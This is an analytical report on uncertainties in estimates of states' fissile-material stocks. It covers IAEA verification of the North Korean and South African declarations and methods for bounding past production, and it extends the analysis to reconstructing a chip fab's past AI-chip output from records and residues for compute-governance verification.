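According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), VERTIC put the country's total capacity, including the older plants, at 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kg of weapon-grade HEU. One year at that rate would produce more than the low end of the panel's range for North Korea's accumulated stock in 2025. It would also require about 68 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.2 percent tails, so a much smaller output from the country's mines would be evidence against the estimate. Fuel for the new reactor has to come from the same centrifuges. Park and Glaser calculate that this fuel takes 7,100 to 10,700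 SWU a year if the reactor only generates electricity, and roughly twice as much if it makes tritium.

North Korea's enrichment capacity is still growing. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) reports that the country's capacity to make weapon-grade material doubled between 2021 and 2025. An annex at Kangson apparently began operating in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that workers then built another extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North had four enrichment plants, running every day. VERTIC's total covers only Yongbyon and Kangson, so any further plant would add to it.

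### China, France, Israel, India and Pakistan

China stopped making HEU for weapons in 1987 and plutonium in about 1990, but estimates of its stocks have continued to change. Older estimates of its plutonium production ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes. Zhang then estimated that China had produced 2 ± 0.5 tonnes and still had 1.8 ± 0.5, figures that Wood and colleagues cited in 2014. The panel now uses Zhang's 2017 report and gives a stock of 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes. This range meets the earlier one only at 2.3 tonnes, and its central estimate is 1.1 tonnes higher, or about 140 significant quantities. The estimate of the HEU stock changed proportionally less, from 16 ± 4 to 14 ± 3 tonnes.

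The panel estimates that France has 25 ± 6 tonnes of HEU available for weapons. It notes that Philippe and Glaser's work on the Pierrelatte plant supports a much lower figure, between 6 ± 2 and 10 ± 2 tonnes. The ranges do not overlap, since the lower estimates reach at most 12 tonnes and the panel's range starts at 19. France has not published the operating history needed to tell which is right. A reader who saw only the main table would conclude that France almost certainly has more than 19 tonnes.

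The size of Israel's plutonium stock depends on how it has used its reactor at Dimona. The panel estimates 0.87 ± 0.1 tonnes, assuming that the reactor has made some tritium since 1997. Without tritium production, the stock could be as high as 1.15 tonnes, which is above the stated range. The panel also lists about 0.3 tonnes of HEU that Israel may have obtained illicitly from the United States by 1965. The public evidence about the Apollo plant, the alleged source, is inconclusive.

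India's total depends mainly on which material is counted. The panel estimates that India has 0.73 ± 0.17 tonnes of weapons plutonium. India also has 11 ± 6 tonnes of plutonium separated from power-reactor fuel, which the panel does not count as weapons material because India intends it for breeder reactors. That plutonium could be used in weapons, and counting it would make India's total about sixteen times as large. The panel believes that India's 6.1 tonnes of HEU are for submarine reactors and enriched to only 30 to 45 percent. At 30 percent, they would contain about 1.8 tonnes of uranium-235.

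Pakistan makes both HEU and plutonium for weapons. The estimate of its plutonium stock assumes that it reprocesses the fuel from all four of its production reactors at Khushab. Any fuel left in storage would lower the figure.

The table gives the panel's estimates of material in weapons or available for weapons at the beginning of 2025, except that India's HEU is naval fuel. Each percentage is the stated error divided by the estimate.

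| State | Plutonium (tonnes) | Error | HEU (tonnes) | Error | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 ± 8 | 9% | 672 ± 120 | 18% | reactor histories; separative work |
| United States | 38.4 | none stated | 361 | none stated | official accounts |
| France | 6 ± 1.0 | 17% | 25 ± 6 | 24% | outside estimates |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | none stated | 22 | none stated | official accounts |
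| China | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 21% | 14 ± 3 | 21% | Zhang's reconstruction |
| Israel | 0.87 ± 0.1 | 11% | 0.3 | none stated | reactor model; alleged diversion |
| India | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 23% | 6.1 ± 2.4 | 39% | outside estimates |
| Pakistan | 0.62 ± 0.21 | 34% | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 29% | outside estimates |
| North Korea | 0.04 | none stated | 0.33–1.86 | 70% either side of the midpoint | reactor signs; plant capacity |

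The American and British entries have no stated error because the official accounts give only inventory differences. The entry for North Korean plutonium also has no stated error, although the 2020 estimate has an error of 20 percent.

### What a range means when nothing can check it

Published estimates use the ± sign for two different kinds of range. Wood and colleagues define production uncertainty as, in most cases, a standard error. If the ± 8 tonnes for Russian plutonium is a standard error, the true figure has about one chance in three of being outside the range. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's ± 9.9 kg is the range between two assumptions about one reactor, that it ran at the low power in every campaign or at the high power in every campaign, and it has no probability attached. If the errors in the five campaigns were independent, they would combine to about 4.6 kg.

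An analyst can usually repeat a measurement and see how often the stated error holds, but a measured stock becomes an estimate once inspectors lose access. The IAEA could report that Iran had 274.8 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in February 2025 because inspectors still had access to it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and early 2026, and by March 2026 the panel described that material as unsafeguarded and Iranian production as uncertain.

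For states that were never open to inspection, the only way to test estimates is to see how closely earlier ones matched better information that came later. The 1986 estimates for the United States were close to the declared totals, but early estimates of British HEU production were less than half of what the official account implied. In the French and Chinese cases, the better information also came from outside analysts, so the new figures may change again. These cases suggest that a stated range usually covers the errors analysts thought of, and that larger errors come from a wrong assumption about the plant, such as its capacity, its years of operation or what it was making.

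Warhead counts cannot provide an independent check either, because Kristensen and Korda base theirs partly on estimates of how much fissile material each state has made. They calculate that North Korea may have had enough for at least 90 warheads and had probably assembled about 60. If its HEU stock is near the bottom of the panel's range, the figure of 90 is too high, and comparing it with the stock estimate would not reveal the error.

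## Can a declaration of past production be shown to be complete?

In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors checked the first declarations of North Korea and South Africa, which had both run secret nuclear programmes. Both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged them to make these declarations. Inspectors soon found that North Korea's declaration was wrong but never learned by how much. They accepted South Africa's declared HEU after nearly two years of work, although they could not rule out that the country had made more.

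### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) reports that officials admitted to separating about 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in spring 1990, though Fetter had understood them to claim that they had separated none. They said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods from the small reactor at Yongbyon. Albright calculated that the declared amount would have required about 70 of the roughly 7,700 rods in the core.

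Inspectors took swabs from the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories then measured the americium-241 on the swabs. This isotope comes from the decay of plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing separates the two elements, so the americium starts to build up again from almost nothing. If a swab contains x grams of americium-241 and y grams of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

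t = (1/λ) × ln[(x + y) / y]

where λ is about 0.048 per year. After one year, americium makes up about 5 percent of x + y, after two years about 9 percent, and after three years about 14 percent. The swabs pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The operators had washed the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so distorted these dates. The IAEA therefore also sampled nearby surfaces that the operators had never cleaned with solvents and found the same kind of inconsistency.

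The plutonium's isotopes did not fit the declaration either. Plutonium-240 accumulates while fuel is in a reactor, so separated plutonium and the plutonium left in the waste from the same fuel should contain the same share of it. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, a review by Malte Göttsche of RWTH Aachen University in Germany, the plutonium that North Korea presented contained 2.4 percent plutonium-240, while the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25 percent. The difference implied that the operators had also processed other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and would therefore have contained more plutonium.

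North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment with research reactor fuel had mixed with the new waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation in the core. It provided few operating records to support this. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove box results.

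The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea had left out grams or kilograms of plutonium. Extra fuel from the research reactor would have yielded at most a few tens of grams, but extra fuel from the small reactor could have yielded several kilograms. Waste might have settled the question, and satellite photographs showed two suspected waste sites near the reprocessing plant, one of which North Korea had covered with earth and landscaped. North Korea called both sites military and refused access. When the IAEA demanded special inspections in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal.

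The inspectors also wanted to measure a few hundred rods from chosen positions in the reactor, to find out whether the core was the original one from 1986. They needed to know each rod's position because fuel at the centre of the core receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod could be either a newer rod or one from the edge. In May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded the core in about a month and instead offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which position a rod had come from.

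Albright could only put bounds on how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The lower bound was the declared 100 grams. For the upper bound, he assumed that operators had removed between half the core and all of it, 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel, during a shutdown in 1989. At about 0.28 kg of plutonium per tonne, that fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg, and reprocessing would have recovered 6 to 13 kg, or 60 to 130 times the declared amount. The true amount is still unknown, and current estimates of North Korea's stock differ by about 5 kg as a result.

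### South Africa's missing uranium-235

South Africa submitted its initial report in October 1991. Its Y-Plant had made HEU for over a decade, so inspectors had far more to check than in North Korea, but South Africa gave them access to its records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors examined operating and accounting records, some from the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. They also checked electricity use since 1980, analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium, and visited every site they asked to see.

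The IAEA Bulletin (1995) describes two checks. The inspectors first compared the declared stock with recorded production, imports and use, and these agreed. They then compared the uranium-235 in the products and tails with the amount in the natural uranium fed into the plants. They found discrepancies for both the Y-Plant and a larger plant that made only LEU, and the sign of the discrepancies could mean that some uranium-235 was missing.

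The tails were the likeliest cause. South Africa had measured its HEU and LEU precisely, but plant managers saw little value in the depleted uranium and had not weighed or analysed it carefully. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, explains that it sat in some 600 cylinders, filled in layers whose uranium-235 content varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. The average was 0.456 percent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. For about 371 tonnes of tails, that gives an error of

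370,643 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

South Africa published a figure of 526 kg, which is two standard errors. South African officials said this was more than five times the actual discrepancy. From this, Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kg, or about four significant quantities, was missing from the balance.

The discrepancy was therefore well within the error, but this was weak evidence that the declaration was complete. With a standard error of 263 kg and the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors would set the alarm at about 434 kg, and they would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a shortfall only if it reached about 870 kg. Cochran estimated that the plant had made the equivalent of 735 ± 53 kg of 90 percent HEU, containing about 660 kg of uranium-235. South Africa could have hidden all of it without reliably setting off the alarm. The inspectors needed other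 evidence to support the declaration, and nearly all of it came from the owner's records.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. It had completed six bombs and made the HEU core for a seventh, then melted down the HEU and returned it to the civil authorities ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The declared material included the HEU from the bombs, so the announcement did not contradict the 1992 finding. But the inspectors had visited a military site in the Kalahari desert, seen a metal shed with a concrete floor and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. They later learned that South Africa had drilled test shafts at the site.

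The agency's team re-examined the records, including those from periods when the plant had been shut down. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says the discrepancy at the Y-Plant had become much smaller, but gives no figures. The team also used thousands of operating records to calculate how much HEU the plant could have made, and found this consistent with the declared amount. An audit of transfers between the civil authority and the weapons makers indicated that all the HEU had been returned. The discrepancy at the LEU plant was still unresolved.

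South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons documents by the day before the announcement. The IAEA team recommended that the government destroy the remaining archive after three months, even though such records could support a declaration, because drawings of a bomb would help other states build one. According to Göttsche, inspectors declared the HEU fully accounted for only several years later, when they had properly measured the tails and other waste.

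### How the doubt grows with output

South Africa's programme was small. At the same percentage error, doubling a state's cumulative production doubles the tonnage in doubt. The table applies two error rates to plutonium, the 5.5 percent implied by the estimate of Russian production and the 1 percent that Wood and colleagues expect from sampling every Russian reactor.

| Plutonium produced | In doubt at 5.5% | Significant quantities | In doubt at 1% | Significant quantities |
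|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 tonnes | 5.5 kg | 0.7 | 1 kg | 0.1 |
| 1 tonne | 55 kg | 7 | 10 kg | 1 |
| 10 tonnes | 550 kg | 69 | 100 kg | 13 |
| 145 tonnes (Russia) | 8 tonnes | 1,000 | 1.45 tonnes | 181 |

Methods that could confirm that a small programme's declaration is complete to within one weapon's worth of material would leave hundreds of weapons' worth in doubt if applied to Russia.

The percentage error in total production falls as output accumulates if each year's error is random, because random errors largely cancel, as they do in weighing at a single plant. Suppose a state makes 5 tonnes a year for 16 years and each year's figure has an independent error of 6 percent, or 0.3 tonnes. The error in the 80-tonne total is 0.3 × √16 = 1.2 tonnes, or 1.5 percent. If one badly calibrated power meter caused the error every year, the total would be off by 4.8 tonnes, still 6 percent. Analysts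 who estimate past production from a reactor's rated power usually face this second kind of error.

### Adding up thirteen reactors

The same distinction determines how accurate a sampling programme could be. For each Russian reactor, Wood and colleagues combined the graphite method's 2.55 percent error with 2 percent for losses in reprocessing, which gives about 3.2 percent. If all the errors are independent, they add as squares:

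√(0.20² + 0.28² + … + 0.53²) ≈ 1.45 tonnes

If the estimates for all thirteen reactors are wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, the errors add up to about 4.7 tonnes.

The true value is probably closer to the second figure, because similar reactors would share most of the 2.4 percent error from nuclear cross-sections. Reprocessing losses are also likely to be similar for all the reactors at a site, since their fuel went through the same plants.

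| Assumption about the errors | Error in the total | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1.45 tonnes | 181 |
| All reactors share the cross-section error | 3.6 tonnes | about 450 |
| Reactors at each of the three sites also share the reprocessing error | 3.9 tonnes | about 490 |
| All errors fully shared | 4.7 tonnes | about 590 |

Analysts could reduce the shared part of the error by measuring several elements in each reactor, because the errors in those elements' cross-sections would partly cancel. They could also test the method on more reactors with well-known output, since a shared error would appear as the same bias each time. The close result at Trawsfynydd suggests that the bias may be small, but one test cannot establish that. Even in the worst case in the table, the error is smaller than the current 8 tonnes.

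Breaking an error into parts also shows which measurements are worth making. For Russian HEU, Wood and colleagues found that perfect measurements of the uranium-235 in the tails would reduce the 120-tonne error by only 7 to 10 tonnes, because uncertainty about total separative work dominates. They calculated that knowing the separative work to within 1 percent would reduce the error to 45 tonnes. That figure seems to omit their allowance of 9 million SWU for uncertainty about how much of that work went into reactor fuel. Including it gives about 60 tonnes, or more than 2,000 significant quantities.

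### Material available for weapons

Production is only the first term in the quantity that matters for disarmament, which is how much material a state could still put into weapons:

M<sub>W</sub> = M<sub>P</sub> − M<sub>T</sub> − M<sub>L</sub> − M<sub>U</sub>

Here M<sub>P</sub> is production, M<sub>T</sub> the material used in tests, M<sub>L</sub> losses to waste, and M<sub>U</sub> other uses, such as naval fuel or material converted for civil reactors. Written out in full, the variance that Wood and colleagues give for it is

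Var(M<sub>W</sub>) = Var(M<sub>P</sub>) + Var(M<sub>T</sub>) + Var(M<sub>L</sub>) + Var(M<sub>U</sub>)
− 2Cov(M<sub>P</sub>, M<sub>T</sub>) − 2Cov(M<sub>P</sub>, M<sub>L</sub>) − 2Cov(M<sub>P</sub>, M<sub>U</sub>)
+ 2Cov(M<sub>T</sub>, M<sub>L</sub>) + 2Cov(M<sub>T</sub>, M<sub>U</sub>) + 2Cov(M<sub>L</sub>, M<sub>U</sub>)

The covariance terms are zero if the errors are unrelated. Suppose a state made 100 tonnes and used 40, and each figure is uncertain by 5 percent. With unrelated errors, the remaining 60 tonnes would be uncertain by √(5² + 2²) ≈ 5.4 tonnes. If the same faulty instrument measured both, the errors would partly cancel in the subtraction, and the uncertainty would be only 5 − 2 = 3 tonnes. Errors shared among the figures for tests, losses and other uses would instead increase the uncertainty.

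Estimates of losses can be badly wrong, as the American revisions of plutonium in waste showed. According to Göttsche, a Kazakh survey team around 2012 found plutonium residue in five new areas of the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in some cases enough for a weapon. A state could also exploit this uncertainty by declaring its production honestly but overstating its losses to hide material.

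As a state disarms, its weapons stock M<sub>W</sub> shrinks, but the production error in it does not. Suppose a state removes 3 tonnes of plutonium a year from its weapons stock. If the standard error in the size of the stock is 8 tonnes, a range of two standard errors either side covers 32 tonnes, so the date when the stock reaches zero is uncertain by almost eleven years. With a standard error of 1.45 tonnes, the range would be about two years. The more detailed projection for Russia by Wood and colleagues gives similar ranges of over a decade with current estimates and about three years with graphite sampling. The three-year range appears to depend on the errors being independent. With a shared error of 3.9 tonnes, the range in the simple example would be about five years.

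Long before that date, the uncertainty would affect negotiations. Göttsche gives the example of a state with 300 warheads and enough other material for 1,000 more, give or take 300. The uncertainty is then as large as the declared arsenal, and a rival might refuse further cuts for fear that the state could quickly rebuild.

### Combining records, waste and simulation

Göttsche's group at Aachen has tried to make declarations easier to test by combining evidence that inspectors would otherwise examine separately. The group's main example uses the highly radioactive waste from reprocessing, which can remain accessible after the owner has dismantled the reactor.

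In the simulated case, a state declares a campaign it ran in a heavy-water reactor ten years ago. It hides another from thirty years ago, which produced purer weapon-grade plutonium, and the waste from both is in the same tank. Inspectors measure five isotopes in the mixture, with a 5 percent error in each, and try to find the history that produced them. There are five unknowns: the age of each batch of waste, how much irradiation its fuel received, and the proportions of the mixture.

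Inspectors can in principle detect a mixture of waste from two campaigns because isotopes with different half-lives give it different apparent ages. Suppose that both batches originally contained the same concentration of each isotope and that 40 percent of the waste is from the recent campaign. Europium-154, with a half-life of 8.6 years, would have fallen to 23 percent of its original level, as if all the waste were 18 years old. Caesium-137, with a half-life of about thirty years, would have fallen to 62 percent, as if the waste were 21 years old, so no single campaign would fit both measurements. But a 5 percent error in the caesium measurement alone shifts its apparent age by about two years, so inspectors would need more than these two isotopes.

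To find the most likely history, the group used Bayes' theorem:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

Here x is a possible history and y is the measured waste. A computer simulates many histories and favours those that would have produced waste like the sample. The term p(x) is what the inspectors believed beforehand, which can include the state's declaration. With no prior information except broad limits on age and irradiation, the method recovered both campaigns. When the group also assumed that the declaration of the recent campaign was accurate, the uncertainty about the hidden one fell by 30 to 50 percent. An accurate but incomplete declaration can therefore help expose what the state left out. False declared values could skew the results, but inspectors can allow for this by giving those values wider margins.

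Jung and colleagues extended the work to also identify the type of reactor. In 600 simulated cases covering three types, the method misidentified one reactor and was inconclusive for another. However, the simulated measurements came from the same simplified reactor models that the method used to interpret them, so the test could not reveal errors in those models. The study was also limited to mixtures of at most two batches, whereas a real tank could contain waste from many.

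Göttsche thinks inspectors could check a new North Korean declaration against waste, samples from the reactor and satellite images. To deceive them, a state would have to invent a history consistent with all of this evidence. He expected the full set of methods to need at least another decade of development.

### Deferring verification

States are unlikely to let inspectors weigh the material inside working warheads. Göttsche describes a proposal by Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers to postpone that measurement. A state would declare its total stock and divide it into an open and a closed segment. Inspectors could check the open segment but not the closed one, which would contain the warheads and any other material the state still needed for military purposes. As the state disarmed, it would move material out of the closed segment, and inspectors would measure the material as it left. Only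 about 15 percent of the world's HEU and 7 percent of its separated plutonium were in weapons in 2019, so a large share of the total could be open from the start.

Suppose a state declares 100 tonnes of plutonium, with 70 in the open segment and 30 in the closed one. If inspectors find the 70 tonnes and later measure 30 leaving the closed segment, they have confirmed everything the state declared. But their measurements would match the declaration equally well if the state had left out another 5 tonnes. Only an independent estimate of production could expose the hidden plutonium. Deferred verification gives inspectors time to obtain that estimate but does not replace it. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting 5 missing tonnes, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they would need an estimate with a standard error of no more than 1.5 tonnes.

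### Proof or bounds

No inspection can prove that a declaration is complete. Sampling every declared reactor reveals nothing about an undeclared one, and if the undeclared reactor had its own supply of uranium, the declared sites' accounts would still balance. One inconsistent swab can refute a declaration, as in North Korea, but consistent swabs cannot rule out other possibilities, however many are taken. In South Africa, the IAEA could say only that it had no information suggesting there were undeclared facilities.

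Inspectors can make a declaration more credible, but they depend largely on the owner's cooperation. The IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has accepted the stronger inspection rules and the agency has resolved every anomaly it found. States have no legal duty to detail their past activities, so a state that wants to be believed has to volunteer them. Accepting a declaration therefore depends partly on trusting the state, and a government that did not trust South Africa in 1993 could reasonably have asked for the tails measurements first.

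The reply to this is that policy does not need proof. Wood and colleagues want confident upper bounds on the material available for weapons, and Göttsche argues that inspectors need to exclude only a militarily significant number of hidden warheads. For North Korea, he assumes a stock of 35 kg of plutonium known to within 10 percent and 750 kg of HEU known to within 20 percent. At 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU per warhead, the doubt is

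3.5/5 + 150/25 ≈ 7 warheads

This would not show that North Korea had disarmed completely, but it would rule out a large hidden arsenal.

Bounds are less useful for the largest programmes. With the current standard error of 8 tonnes, the one-sided 95 percent bound (1.65 standard errors) would leave room for about 3,300 hidden Russian warheads at 4 kg of plutonium each. An error of 3.9 tonnes would leave room for about 1,600, and an error of 1.45 tonnes for about 600. A bound of 600 may be good enough while both sides have thousands of warheads, but it cannot support an agreement to go down to a hundred. The American stock would raise the same problem and would be harder to check, because much of its plutonium came from heavy-water reactors, for which the physical methods are less mature.

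Owners are sealing up or dismantling the evidence needed for tighter bounds on past production while arsenals are still large and the uncertainty seems tolerable. When Wood and colleagues proposed demonstrating the graphite method on a production reactor at Hanford, workers were due to enclose its core in about twelve months.

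## What traces of past output does a chip factory keep?

Reactor graphite is good evidence of past output because it lasts as long as the plant, only the process of interest changes it in the expected way, its owner cannot easily alter it, and known physics ties it to output. No single part of a chip factory, or fab, has all four properties. However, a fab does have very detailed records, and its suppliers and customers hold copies of some of them.

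### From blank wafer to packaged chip

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs. Fabs buy blank wafers from specialist suppliers and usually process them in lots of 25. Software called the manufacturing execution system gives each lot a number and a product code and directs it from machine to machine. An advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from Averroes, which sells inspection software.

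Most of these steps build the chip in layers. One machine coats the wafer with a film, and another adds a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then prints a pattern in the resist, one rectangle of the wafer at a time. The pattern comes from a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one design. Plasma in an etching chamber removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed.

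Once the layers are finished, testers touch probes to each chip on the wafer, called a die at this stage, and record which ones work. Machines then cut the dies apart, and a packaging plant mounts the working ones on a shared base next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by other companies. After a final test, the chips go to the customer.

| Step | Record or residue | Who else may hold a copy |
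|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers arrive | orders and deliveries | wafer supplier |
| Lot starts | lot number and product code | customer, in part |
| Lithography | exposure counts, use of each photomask | suppliers of the machine and its light source |
| Coating and etching | machine readings, films on chamber walls | gas suppliers, for deliveries |
| Wafer test | map of working and failed dies | customer |
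| Packaging | which die went into which package | packaging company, memory makers |

### How many chips come from a wafer

To turn a number of wafers into a number of chips, analysts first estimate how many whole dies fit on a wafer. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, the standard formula is

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second allows for the incomplete dies around the round edge. Nvidia's H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres, so

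N ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

Yield is the share of those dies that work. 10,000 wafers hold about 635,000 candidate dies, so a yield of 60 percent gives about 380,000 working chips and a yield of 80 percent gives about 510,000. The difference of nearly 130,000 chips would fill about 8,000 clusters of 16. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to register any cluster larger than 16 chips.

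Yield is hard to guess from outside because large dies are so sensitive to defects. In the simplest model, defects fall at random with density D, and a die works if it has none:

Y = e<sup>−AD</sup>

For an 814 square millimetre die, a yield of 60 percent corresponds to 6.3 defects per 100 square centimetres and a yield of 80 percent to 2.7. Few people outside the fab and its customer would know which yield is closer to the real one. The model understates how many dies are usable. Nvidia enables only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on an H100, so a die with a defect in one block may still be good enough to sell.

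Some chips fail during packaging, and some newer AI chips combine two large dies in one package, which halves the number of chips per wafer. The fab's test results would remove most of this uncertainty, because they include a result for every die.

### Lot histories

The manufacturing execution system has the most direct evidence of output. According to *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by someone who works in the industry but not in an advanced fab, the system records which machines each lot visited, when each step started and stopped, any abnormalities, and the measurements. Counting the finished wafers under each product code would give the fab's output of each product. The inspector would have to count individual wafers rather than lots, because some wafers break and engineers split lots for experiments. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) advertises software that traces how lots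 divide and recombine, and can follow individual dies.

No public source reports how long the leading fabs keep these histories. The volume of data gives them a reason to delete some of it. In the essay's example, a fab has 1,000 machines with 250 signals each, and each signal produces 500 kilobytes an hour, for a total of about 1,000 terabytes a year. That assumes one reading per second, and newer machines can take 100. Lot histories are much smaller. Ten thousand wafers make 400 lots, and 1,000 steps per lot give 400,000 entries. At a kilobyte per entry, the whole history would take less than half a gigabyte, so saving space is not a reason to delete lot histories.

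The histories distinguish AI chips from other products only as reliably as the product codes do. If a fab deleted a lot's history to hide output, the readings from hundreds of machines would still show that they had processed something. Changing the lot's product code would be harder to detect, because the wafer counts would still balance. Enrichment plants pose the same problem, since an owner can claim to have made reactor fuel when the plant made HEU.

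An inspector could check what a product code stands for by examining the product. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that analysts can infer a chip's performance from its design files or by taking a finished chip apart. Examining a chip would expose an AI chip passed off as something slower, if the inspector could get one from the disputed lots.

### Photomask counts

Each photomask carries part of one design, so counts of how often a fab has used each mask distinguish products without relying on a code. The counts also convert easily into chips. Lithography machines can print at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, so each H100 die needs its own exposure. Making 10,000 wafers of H100s therefore takes at least 630,000 exposures for each layer, plus some for incomplete dies at the edge.

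The count of how many times a mask has been used is another entry in the fab's own software. A fab can have several copies of the same mask and can destroy them when the product is discontinued. A surviving mask shows that the fab was equipped to make the design, but not how many chips it made. Light gradually damages masks and leaves a haze on them. Technicians clean off the haze, and nobody appears to have tested whether the remaining damage could show how many times a mask was used.

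### Exposure counts and service records

Lithography machines also have a total exposure count, which is less useful for identifying products. The machine prints small dies several at a time, for example about eight phone processors of 100 square millimetres in one exposure. A wafer therefore needs roughly the same number of exposures per layer whatever the product. Suppose a fab's machines have made 56 million exposures in total. If each wafer took 80 exposures in each of 70 layers, the fab processed

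56,000,000 / (80 × 70) = 10,000 wafers

If the chips had 60 layers instead, the fab processed about 11,700 wafers. An analyst can use the total to check the number of wafers processed, but would still need to know the mix of products.

This evidence is attractive because outsiders may have a copy. Cymer, which ASML owns, makes lasers for lithography machines. Under its service programme, customers' running costs scale with wafer output, and Cymer monitors the lasers remotely around the clock, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources*. Photonics Online (2015) describes a later tool that collects laser data for each exposure field. A supplier that charges by use needs to measure that use, and its records would give an inspector a figure the fab could not change on its own.

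These programmes cover lasers for deep-ultraviolet machines, not the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest layers. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, also maintains and upgrades machines in its customers' fabs. This work earned it 8.2 billion euros in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML says in its annual report that its support engineers use machine diagnostics in the field. But neither company has published how long it keeps usage data, and contracts may forbid sharing it. A fab could also disconnect the remote monitoring and service its own machines. Nobody appears to have tried to reconstruct a fab's output from a supplier's records.

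### Purchases, electricity and emissions

Blank wafers are the closest counterpart to the natural uranium that feeds an enrichment plant, and the suppliers keep their own records, often in another country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring of key materials as one tool for tracing chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting access to silicon wafers and EUV machines.

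Wafer deliveries set only an upper limit on output, because a wafer can become AI chips, phone processors or a test piece that the fab scraps. If a large fab uses a million wafers a year and its accounts balance to within 1 percent, they could still be off by 10,000 wafers, enough for 380,000 or more H100s. Gas and chemical purchases are an even less precise guide, because consumption varies with the recipe and a fab can stockpile. Companies generally keep invoices for some years for tax purposes, but not for the life of a plant.

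Electricity bills show when a fab was running, and the electricity company has a copy. They reveal little about what the fab made, because much of the power goes to air handling and cooling, which run whether or not the machines are busy. Fabs also emit fluorinated gases from etching and cleaning. Some, such as carbon tetrafluoride, stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, far longer than the krypton-85 that helps reveal reprocessing. But fabs destroy much of this gas before it reaches the chimney, and aluminium smelters emit the same compound. Neither the bills nor the gases would show whether a fab made AI chips or other chips.

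### Films inside the machines

The films that build up on the walls of coating and etching chambers most resemble the evidence left in a nuclear plant. They form only while the chamber is running, so in principle they should thicken with the amount of processing.

Fabs remove these deposits because flakes of old film ruin wafers. *Tool Talk*, from the equipment maker Applied Materials, explains that fabs clean chambers frequently and time the cleaning by the number of wafers or by RF hours, the time that the radio-frequency power sustaining the plasma has been on. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* suggests a dry clean, in which plasma strips the walls, as often as every 10 hours of processing. At longer intervals, technicians open the chamber and wash it, or swap some of the parts and clean the old ones elsewhere.

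SPTS (2021), another equipment maker, describes a customer that extended the time between cleans from 200 RF hours to between 550 and 600. The customer was making radio chips on gallium arsenide, not AI chips on silicon, so its intervals are only a rough guide. Even 600 hours is 25 days of continuous running, whereas the graphite would have stayed in Fetter's production reactor for forty years.

A fab's exhaust pipes and pumps may keep deposits for longer, much as the pipes of enrichment plants do, though technicians also clean or replace them when they clog. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to estimate output from these deposits. It would be difficult in any case, because fabs use the same silicon compounds, metals and fluorine gases for AI chips and for many other products, and processing wafers does not shift any isotope ratio. A film might show that a chamber had processed wafers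 recently, but not which chips were on them.

### Test and packaging records

Records from the last steps refer to individual chips. Amkor, which packages and tests chips for other companies, can mark each package with a barcode that links it to its original wafer, its position there, and the materials and equipment used. Sattu's *Unit-Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* gives the retention periods as at least 15 years for carmakers and five years for commercial customers. *The Importance of Long-Term Data Archiving in The Semiconductor Test Industry*, by yieldWerx, which sells archiving software, explains that a carmaker will want to know why a car failed, perhaps after a decade, while companies that replace their products every year have less need of old data.

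Records for AI chips fall in the group that is kept for less time. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so a packaging company with a five-year rule could start deleting its records of them in 2027. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes and packages most AI chips, has its own rules and may keep data for longer.

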